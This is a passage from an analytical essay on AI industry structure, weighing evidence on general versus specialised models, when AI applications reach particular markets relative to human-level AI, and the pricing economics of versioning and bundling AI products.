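The olympiad results were similar. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same submission limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI's engineers dropped the subtasks and the elaborate ranking. They sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned some of the engineers' methods on its own,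 such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

This is good evidence that a new general model can overtake a specialised version of the previous one. It can't show that specialising a model of the same generation is worthless, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning than o1. OpenAI could presumably have specialised o3 in the same way, and the result might have done better still.

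Later work at NVIDIA supports that guess. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) added a contest-specific procedure for generating, grouping and ranking programs to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems without retraining.

A specialised system then set the record. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) retrained NVIDIA's Nemotron models on 22,000 past contest problems. They prepared one version for the 2026 olympiad and ran it on the problems before these became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The olympiad did not supervise the run, but the team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions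 and internet access.

Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts with feedback rather than from specialised training. In the version that the team tested on the 2025 problems, retraining raised the large model's score on a single attempt from about 273 points to 304. A procedure that submits ten programs and uses their scores to try again, for up to five rounds, then raised it to 502. On single attempts, the retrained model earned 50.7% of the available points, compared with 66.0% for GLM 5.2, a general-purpose model. Ficek and colleagues didn't report a score for GLM 5.2 with the same five rounds of correction. They retrained their model on worked solutions from another general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

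In programming contests, the specialised part that helped most was usually the software around the model, and the model itself can be general-purpose.

### Mathematics

The same thing happened in mathematics, but faster. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

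A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Google's entry was partly specialised, since the company had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to consult. But unlike AlphaProof, it belonged to the model family that Google sells for general use.

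Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems in mathematics, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This makes it unlikely that the model relied on a search procedure that engineers had designed around a problem, as AlphaProof did, but it doesn't show how much mathematics OpenAI put into the model's training.

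General models now do the work that AlphaProof and other specialised systems built on Lean once did, but Lean, a narrow tool, is still used to check proofs. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer could check. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, again with a Lean proof of the main result.

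### Images, proteins and storms

Specialised models still have a clear advantage in some kinds of work, and interpreting medical images is the best-documented example. Sellergren and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemini 2.5 Pro on several types of image. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives an F1 score for three conditions.

| Images | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
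|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 64.9 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 69.8 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Skin | 71.8 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays from a source outside the training data | 50.1 | 45.3 | 39.2 |

MedGemma 4B has only 4 billion parameters and cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the study. But its two largest leads were on images from sources that Google had also used for training. Its lead was much smaller on the unfamiliar chest X-rays, and the general model did better on skin images. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) also found that specialist models often did better on the kinds of image they had trained on but generalised poorly to rare kinds, for which a general model was a reasonable alternative.

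Google also ran these tests itself, on its own models, and the general models date from 2025, so a newer one may have closed part of the gap. Google recommends MedGemma to developers who need low costs, a model that never changes, offline use, or particular image skills, and says that the largest general models may still be the better choice for others.

AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure and Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are further from what general-purpose language models do. The hurricane model appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. In November, AFP reported that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

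Data on protein structures, storms and retinas are measurements that people seldom write down in sentences, so training a model on most of the internet gives it very few of them. For proteins and storms, the model also has to output the positions of thousands of atoms or a storm's path and strength, rather than language. A language model trained on every meteorology textbook still hasn't learned to turn this morning's pressure readings into a storm track. In all three fields, developers have a clear target for training because someone can check the answers against an experiment, a diagnosis or the weather.

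Developers could in principle add such data to a general model, as Google's skin results suggest. But standard tests of general models rarely cover protein structures or storm tracks, so it is hard to say how far these models lag behind specialised ones. They may not need to catch up, because a general assistant can send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and explain the result. The user would then see a single product, even though a specialised model made the prediction.

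### What a specialised product adds

Application companies often say their products beat general chatbots at the work they were built for. The best evidence on this concerns OpenEvidence, whose tool answers doctors' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. The company estimates that about 40% of physicians use it. Two studies compared the tool with general models in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

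*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the earlier study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A panel of three AI models judged the answers to 500 questions from two public medical tests. The team then collected 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer to these without knowing which system had written it. The general models scored higher on both tests and on the physicians' questions.

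Both sellers objected. OpenEvidence said general models had probably seen the public questions during training, a concern the study's reviewers had also raised. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because it had refused their request for access to its system to build their own medical AI. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, found the results on the 100 real questions the most convincing part, though Ghassemi thought the ratings would favour the more fluent and conversational models.

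In the later study, by contrast, the specialised tool, OpenEvidence, did better than the general models. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialities. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, the share of comparisons OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. The equivalent figures were −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

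Many of these wins were narrow. Against Claude, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 38% of comparisons, and in many of the rest they saw no difference. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter of the pair, and longer answers tended to get better marks, so brevity may partly explain its last place. OpenEvidence also played a large part in the study, emailing the survey to 12,000 physicians, of whom about 1% completed it. However, the researchers were not affiliated with the company, and an independent statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

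The source of the questions may matter more than any of this. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users, and say that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In each study, the winner was the kind of tool that doctors had chosen to ask. Rodman told Spichak that he also splits his questions between the two kinds of tool, looking up drug doses in OpenEvidence and asking a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

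That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won, by a smaller margin, on questions from HealthBench, one of the public tests on which the NYU team had found the general models ahead. The NYU team used AI models as judges, while Feng and colleagues used physicians. But when Feng's team had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, they also generally favoured OpenEvidence. The disagreement is unresolved for now, and neither study measured whether patients did any better.

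The later study compared finished systems, so even if its result is right, OpenEvidence's advantage could come from retraining its model, from the medical sources it searches, or from the way it lays out an answer. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization", which covers all three. A doctor may have a good reason to buy a specialised product even if the model inside it is no better than a general one.

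### Could the same data go into a general model?

A 2025 post, *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*, argues for training separate models by reinforcement learning ("RL"). It says developers can already get high performance on a task reliably by collecting good data, building a test, and training an existing language model until it passes. It argues that general reasoning is less certain to carry over from one field to another, since large gains on olympiad mathematics had not, at the time, brought similar gains elsewhere. It concludes that a cautious investor would do better to back well-defined tasks.

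The post also predicts that specialised models will be cheaper to run and harder to copy, since a company can keep its data private. It is more tentative about development costs, acknowledging Barnett's point that a general model might be cheaper to develop if its developer can spread the cost over enough tasks.

The best reply came from a commenter who accepted that task-specific data matters but denied that it has to go into a separate model. Large language models don't seem to suffer much from "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a model worse at another, so a developer can add the data for every task to one general model. If that developer has the same data as a company that retrains an open model for one task, the company's product is no better at that task and worse at everything else.

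The commenter made an exception for the smallest and cheapest models, which may lack the capacity to be good at everything. The NVIDIA results fit this quite well. On single attempts at the 2025 olympiad problems, specialised training raised the small Nemotron model's score by 26.8 percentage points, but the large one's by only 5.2. The large model started from a higher score and got much less of the training, so its size explains only part of the difference. The small model also has the lower inference cost, which is where Barnett expected specialisation to survive.

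*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* takes the commenter's view much further. It claims that whenever a specialised system beats the best general models at diagnosis or legal reasoning, the next general model incorporates the improvement within months, and that general models now lead at virtually every task, with minor exceptions such as the board game Go. The olympiad results fit that pattern, at least until NVIDIA's system set its record. The results for retina images and hurricane forecasts don't, and those exceptions matter to hospitals and coastal cities.

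The argument also assumes that the developer can get the data. The 2025 post's author replied that separate training is most promising for tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or long trial and error, such as driving, work in a particular factory or research that uses obscure software. On this account, publications contain perhaps a tenth of what a scientist needs to know. If the rest stays inside companies that won't share it, general models will remain worse at that work, even if they could have learned it well from the data.

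Another commenter pointed out that dividing the work too finely leaves gaps. A plumbing robot and an electrician robot might each be excellent, yet neither would be able to help someone who gets an electric shock from a tap. Training on broader groups of tasks would close these gaps, but the broader the training, the more a specialised model resembles a general one.

### Specialists that share a model

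An experiment with competing AI agents is sometimes relevant to this argument but easy to overinterpret. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) set up a small market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the task then pays out. An agent therefore makes money by leaving the work in a state that others will pay to continue from. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system replaces agents that go bankrupt.

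In one test, agents answered financial questions about company filings, and each specialised agent could use only one of four tools. After training, the specialists averaged 52.5% correct, compared with 45.0% for a single agent that had every tool. Qi and colleagues then added an agent with every tool to the market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single copy. The agents that specialised in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, and in the web search tool Tavily grew to between five and eight copies each.

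Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the specialists developed precise instructions for a narrow job, while the generalist accumulated broad and diluted ones. This is plausible, but it rests on a single test of about 30 tasks. Dividing the work also didn't always help. On a set of mathematics problems, the specialists' best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, but their average was only 43.9%.

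The experiment offers little guidance to a company deciding whether to train separate models. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, which did not change during the experiment, and differed only in their prompts, tools and bids. A long list of instructions can distract a model from the ones that matter, but it doesn't follow that training a model on law makes it worse at accounting. The experiment does support the argument, made earlier by commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, that even the most capable model has to be given the right context for each job. A company could provide that context with many narrow agents, all running on the same general-purpose model.

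### Drexler's replies

Drexler has returned to his report twice, and his position now allows for general-purpose models. In a 2023 review he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Large language models, he said, showed how one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that they "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build.

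He kept the part of his view about how people use AI. Developers still adapt general models to particular roles through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, which makes them cheaper and more reliable, and he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". He expected the best general applications to use several models, even for language tasks. He also expected the services that deal directly with people and coordinate the other services to become increasingly like general agents.

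He is more confident in his 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that systems with many components "have become dominant". He describes the state of the art as a pool of resources in which developers copy and combine diverse models for thousands of roles, and takes this as support for his old view that intelligence is a resource rather than a single entity.

Drexler is right that leading systems have many parts, as GPT-5's router and NVIDIA's five rounds of correction illustrate. But a system with many parts can use only one model, as the finance agents did. A later model can also take over much of a part's work. OpenAI's engineers built a separate procedure to choose among o1-ioi's programs, and within months o3 was doing much of that checking itself. Drexler's restated view is compatible with all of this, which makes it more defensible than the 2019 version but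 also harder to test. It no longer requires each service to have its own separately trained model, and outside fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting, the comparisons give little reason to expect one.

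## Will systems for particular markets come before human-level AI?

Even if most AI products run on the same few general-purpose models, they may become good enough for their markets at very different times. The order claim says that some will do so before AI reaches human level. One argument for it is that tasks differ in difficulty, so an AI that can't yet do most jobs may still be able to do a few. Because training is expensive, companies that need revenue also have good reason to sell a system as soon as somebody will pay for it. Finally, engineers usually build a weak version of a technology before a strong one, so a system that is useful to someone should come before one that can do everything.

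### Before a powerful AI, a weaker one

The AI researcher Paul Christiano put this argument in general form in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.) He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already change the world radically. If raising a certain sum to train a world-changing AI makes sense today, then raising half as much for a weaker one almost certainly made sense six months ago, because its owner would have made huge profits in the meantime.

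Christiano's forecast goes much further than the claim that systems for particular markets will come before human-level AI. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% when he wrote. Tools for lawyers and programmers could sell well for years without producing growth anywhere near that fast. But the essay's argument doesn't establish that specialised systems will come first, because the slightly worse AI could be a mediocre general assistant that everybody uses a little. The argument would also need tasks to differ in how much ability they demand, so that developers have to start with one market.

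Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed the essay in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, accepted that powerful technologies have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argued that no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure.

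His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. If a change in the design raises that average by 0.2%, to 1.001, the reaction grows almost 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but humans have space programmes and chimpanzees have nothing close. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change in design brought a very wide range of abilities,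 so AI researchers might find such a change too.

A reply to the forum question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes probably exist and asks whether developers would overlook them, which seems to be the right question. If a simple change makes AI much more general, and developers are constantly looking for such changes, they should find it while their models are still weak in other ways. Christiano expected this, since developers would give up some speed or pay more for generality as soon as it was useful enough.

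Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3's generality as "weirdly shallow", and companies have since found many buyers for models that could handle a wide range of tasks long before they had much depth. Yudkowsky could still be right that a further change lies ahead. He also doesn't really dispute the weak version of the claim that systems for particular markets will come first. He allowed that somebody might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator six months before human-level AI, but he didn't think this would affect the eventual outcome.

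### Thresholds that lie close together

Another objection to the claim that systems for particular markets will come first is harder to answer. Commenting in a newsletter on AI Impacts' interview with Hanson, Rohin Shah suggested that people learn so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing knowledge from their culture. He thought that doing almost any task well requires a near-human level of these abilities. If so, even an AI that approached this level gradually, without any sudden discovery, would be good at few tasks for a long time and then soon become good at many.

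Shah thought sudden leaps in AI were unlikely. He considered the number of tasks on which AI beats people a poor measure of progress, because the underlying abilities can improve smoothly while that number barely changes.

A simple example shows how much depends on where the thresholds lie. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a threshold between 0 and 100, and AI can do a task once its ability reaches the threshold. Ability starts at 0 and rises by five points a year, so AI can do everything after 20 years. At ability a, the number of tasks open to AI is

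N(a) = the number of thresholds at or below a

If the thresholds lie at each whole number from 1 to 100, five tasks open every year. In the alternative case, 80 thresholds lie between 90 and 100, and the other 20 are evenly spaced up to 90.

| Year | Ability | Tasks open, even thresholds | Tasks open, 80 thresholds above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 11 |
| 15 | 75 | 75 | 16 |
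| 18 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| 19 | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Systems for particular markets come before human-level AI in both cases, because AI can do some tasks many years before it can do all of them. But this order matters far less when the thresholds are bunched together. With evenly spaced thresholds, AI can do half the tasks ten years before it reaches human level, compared with only 15 months before when they are bunched. On average, AI can first do a task about ten years before it reaches human level in the even case and about three years before in the bunched case. The 20 easy tasks account for most of that three-year average.

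Companies also need time to turn an ability into a product. If this takes two years, an application for a task with a threshold above 90 won't go on sale until human-level AI exists in a laboratory. This applies to ten tasks if the thresholds are evenly spread and to 80 if they are bunched. In the bunched economy, investors could therefore expect earlier applications for only the 20 easiest tasks.

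A leap in ability has a similar effect even if the thresholds are evenly spaced. If ability rose steadily to 60 and then jumped to 100 within a year, AI would become able to do the last 40 tasks in that year. Very fast progress would also shorten the period. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses Tom Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Ability would have to rise by about 27 points a year to do this if the thresholds were evenly spaced, but if they were bunched, the original five points a year would be enough to do it in two years.

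Economic statistics may not show which case applies until late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can improve steadily for years with little effect on total output, because the part of the economy that depends on it starts small. If that part began at 1% of output and its share doubled every year, it would be only 8% after three years but would pass half in the sixth.

### The order that researchers expected

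Surveys show how many years AI researchers expected between different levels of automation, though many of their dates are now mainly of historical interest. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50.

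These figures imply that AI would gain about four percentage points a year for the first decade, two a year for the next 15 years, and about a third of a point a year after that. So the respondents expected the reverse of Shah's pattern, with the last few tasks taking the longest.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also suggests a long gap. Researchers' forecasts for several near-term milestones were earlier than in a previous survey. But a small panel's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI (machines that can do almost every human task) had moved back from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

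*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Each researcher saw only some of the questions. The survey's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than human-level AI in the sense used here, because it includes physical work. "Full automation of labor" required the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues compared the answers with those from a 2022 survey and from the 2016 survey of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

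| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey also covered 39 particular tasks, and respondents gave 33 of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The size of the gap between these forecasts and those for human-level AI matters to the claim that systems for particular markets will come first. The order of the forecasts is no evidence for that claim, since machines can't do every task before they can do any one of them.

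But the answers are too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion about that gap. Respondents expected machines to take over the whole job of a surgeon or an AI researcher only after they could do every task better than people. They expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years after they could do every task, although occupations presumably consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain this.

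The form of the question also greatly affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving put that year 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of its arrival by fixed years gave answers that implied an even chance in 34 years.

The respondents' ranking of tasks has not held up well either. They put simple Python programs and school history essays first, which the AI of 2023 could arguably write already. They put wiring a new house, writing a publishable machine learning paper, and producing theorems for top mathematics journals near the end. The last of the 39 tasks, expected even later than high-level machine intelligence, was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help.

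Experts still disagreed about this two years later. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of an expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30%. OpenAI's models have since settled several open research problems, including the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

AI has also progressed quickly on the software tasks. Coding agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they should easily be able to build a website that takes payments, one of the survey's tasks. Wiring houses and folding laundry depend on robots as well as models, so progress in mathematics and software is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do them.

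### How long a lead do newer forecasts give?

More recent panels have also been too cautious about software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

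A later survey in the series, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked respondents to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

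The same experts thought AGI was much further off. The survey defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050.

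On those dates, coding tools would be on the market for over 20 years, most of a career, before AI could do the rest of office work that well. But experts who underestimated progress in software may have underestimated it elsewhere too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a different group of forecasters got 2025's benchmark scores about right and underestimated revenue growth. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, which would give many applications only a few years on the market before then.

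### Which markets opened first?

Even on one task, AI can take decades to progress from amateur level to beating the best human, but companies can sell it before then. According to *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, chess programs could play like a passable amateur by the late 1960s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Companies were selling chess computers to amateurs well before 1997.

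Image recognition improved sharply in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet did unusually well in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Radiology looked like an obvious market, but the same post reported that the technology had had little effect on radiologists' jobs after eleven years. Radiologists spend much of their time explaining findings to other doctors, and hospitals work in different ways and restrict access to their data. A system that read scans well could therefore be useful without being able to do a radiologist's job.

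Translation had fewer obstacles of this kind, because a user could paste in a text and read the result without anyone's approval. Translations with mistakes were still useful, at least to someone who only wanted the gist of a foreign web page. By the time Drexler published his report, Google could handle twelve language pairs with one model. Protein prediction followed with AlphaFold 2. Its users were scientists, who could check its output in the laboratory.

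These early applications were mostly narrow in ability as well as in market. A chess program couldn't translate a letter, and AlexNet couldn't explain a scan to a doctor. Translation, which draws on knowledge of nearly every subject, was a partial exception.

Yudkowsky remarked that many of language models' abilities seemed to emerge at the same time, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it could summarise a report, translate it and write a short program, though it made too many mistakes to do most paid work unsupervised. Many of the specialised tools built on language models came later, so it would be wrong to say that specialised products came first and general ones followed. The claim that systems for particular markets will come before human-level AI still holds, because ChatGPT was far below human level.

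A coding agent is usually sold for one kind of work but runs on a general-purpose model. Its early success therefore shows that such a model became good enough for programming before it became good enough for other kinds of work. By contrast, the success of an image classifier in 2012 gave no evidence about whether a single model could do several jobs.

Programming is also the best current candidate for meeting the stronger claim about order, which requires AI to do most of the skilled work in a whole field while it still falls well short in others. Whether it does depends on whether the skilled work is writing the code or deciding what to write and checking that the result is right, since AI could take over writing code well before it can do the rest.

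So far, AI has crossed these thresholds in clusters. Many text tasks became possible within a few years of each other, as Shah's view would suggest, while progress on chess, protein structure and driving followed separate timelines. The few abilities Shah describes may cover much of office work but not the whole economy.

### Does training keep abilities uneven?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the remaining markets will open slowly because AI gets good only at what it can practise. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning in "environments", artificial workplaces with tasks and a way to score the results. Mechanize, a company that makes them, says that each one takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to correct one failure seen in a leading model.

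At that pace, correcting 1,000 failures in one profession would take 20 engineers about a year. A developer would pay for this in accountancy, but probably not in a trade with a few thousand customers. If Reed is right, when a market opens to AI will depend on its size as well as on how hard the work is.

Reed considers programming an exception because the internet is full of code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of each step. A model can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion and still play badly. No public archive shows the steps people took in thousands of attempts to negotiate a treaty or raise money for a company, with the outcome of each.

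Reed also doesn't think developers can simulate what is missing. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't reliably judge whether it is getting better at it. Even in programming, according to the essay, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. In other markets, success depends on what customers want, which nobody knows until a product is in use.

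This would make the order claim stronger than Christiano's argument does, because applications would have to come first to supply the practice that developers need to reach human level. But the argument applies best to a developer that tries to improve its AI inside an isolated data centre, whereas the leading developers sell general products to customers in nearly every industry. If those customers share enough information about what worked, one product could collect practice data from hundreds of markets at once, and the markets might then open together.

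Reed concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than the essay supposes, but says AI companies have had more than a year to show this and haven't. OpenAI's results in mathematics are now evidence that it does generalise better, at least within a field. One model made progress on hundreds of different problems, and engineers can't have spent a week preparing it for each. But success in mathematics may not carry over to nursing or sales, because in mathematics, as in programming, the work itself is written and a computer can often check it.

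Reed also quotes a researcher as saying that larger models used to bring several new capabilities at once, whereas developers now have to work to add each one. If so, this would help explain why so many text tasks became possible together, and the remaining markets would be more likely to open one at a time.

A developer could test the disagreement between Shah and Reed by training a model on environments for, say, accountancy, law and logistics, but not insurance, and measuring how much it improved at handling insurance claims. If it improved nearly as much there as in the other three fields, that would mean that the thresholds for office work lie close together and that insurance software built around today's weaknesses will soon be obsolete. If it barely improved, somebody would still have to build the insurance environments, and an insurer's records of past claims would be valuable to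 whoever built them.

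## Why is one general model sold as many products?

A developer whose model is useful in several markets still has to decide how many products to make from it. Some reasons to make several concern price, because buyers differ in how much they will pay and how much they cost to serve. Others concern what customers such as hospitals and law firms need besides a capable model.

### Different versions at different prices

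Suppose 1,000 people would each pay up to $20 a month for a basic assistant and have no use for a more powerful one. Ten firms would each pay up to $5,000 a month for a professional version, or up to $1,000 for the basic one if nothing better were available. For simplicity, suppose also that serving customers costs nothing.

A developer that sells only the professional version will charge $5,000 and earn $50,000 a month from the firms. If it sells only the basic version, it can charge everyone $20 and earn $20,200. Selling both brings in more than either, but the developer can no longer charge the firms $5,000. A firm that buys the basic version for $20 gets something worth $1,000 to it, a gain of $980. It will choose the professional version only if it gains at least as much that way, so the most it will pay is

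$5,000 − ($1,000 − $20) = $4,020

The developer earns $60,200 by selling the full version to ten firms at $4,020 each and the basic version to 1,000 people at $20 each, a practice economists call versioning. The basic version brings in $20,000 from people who would otherwise buy nothing, but it forces the developer to charge the firms $9,800 less in total. With 21 firms, the price cuts would total $20,580, and the developer would earn more by dropping the basic version.

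The developer can also earn more by making the basic version worse. Suppose it leaves out features that only firms need, such as controls for administrators, and firms value the basic version at $100 as a result. Their gain from buying it falls to $80, so the developer can raise the price of the professional version to $4,920, which brings total revenue to $69,200. A seller may therefore leave features out of a cheap version even when including them would cost almost nothing.

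Offering a basic version is worthwhile only if inference costs are low enough. In the original example, if serving each of the 1,000 people cost more than $10.20 a month, the basic version would no longer make up for the $9,800 the developer loses on the firms. The developer could reduce this cost by running the basic version on a smaller model.

Developers sell their assistants in versions. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, subscribers on the $100 and $200 Pro plans, and on the Business and Enterprise plans, can use GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT. GPT-6 Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra, which subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan can also use, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Part of the price difference may reflect computing costs, but OpenAI is still selling access to one model on several sets of terms.

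Anthropic's plans differ mainly in how much use they allow. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and the Max plans at $100 or $200. All these subscribers can use Claude for whatever they like, so the tiers are not evidence for the packaging claim. Versioning supports that claim only when the versions are for different markets, as when a developer charges law firms more for a legal edition.

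A developer has some reason to try this, since a buyer's profession is a fair guide to what the buyer will pay. But the example assumes that the firms can't go to another seller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found in late November that OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models had the same list price. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A developer that charged lawyers far more for the same model would lose many of them to a rival or to its own general product, so the legal edition has to include something they can't easily get elsewhere.

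### When one bundle earns more

Versioning separates buyers by how much they will pay, but a developer can also gain by selling everyone the same bundle of tools. Suppose buyer A would pay $90 for a legal tool and $10 for a coding tool, while buyer B would pay $10 for the legal tool and $90 for the coding tool. If the developer sells the tools separately, its best price for each is $90. Each buyer takes one, and the developer earns $180. If it sells the bundle for $100, both buyers take it and the developer earns $200.

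The bundle earns more because the two buyers have opposite tastes, so they value each product differently but the whole collection equally. If both valued legal work at $90 and coding at $10, the developer would earn $200 whether it sold the two products together or separately.

Bundling has a long history in software, where one more copy costs the seller almost nothing. An AI developer, by contrast, has to cover inference costs. Suppose two buyers each value one tool at $90 and another at $10, and serving one buyer with one task costs $30. If the developer sells the tools separately at $90, each buyer uses only one, and the developer makes a profit of $120. If it sells both as a $100 bundle, buyers use both tools because they have already paid, so the developer serves four tasks and makes only $80. The bundle would be more profitable only if serving a task cost less than the $10 that each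 buyer's second tool is worth to them.

This favours separate applications only over a bundle with a flat price and unlimited use. The developer could also sell one general product for a $60 access fee plus $30 for each task. Buyer A would pay $90 to use it for legal work and would not use it for coding, because coding is worth less than $30 to A. Buyer B would do the reverse.

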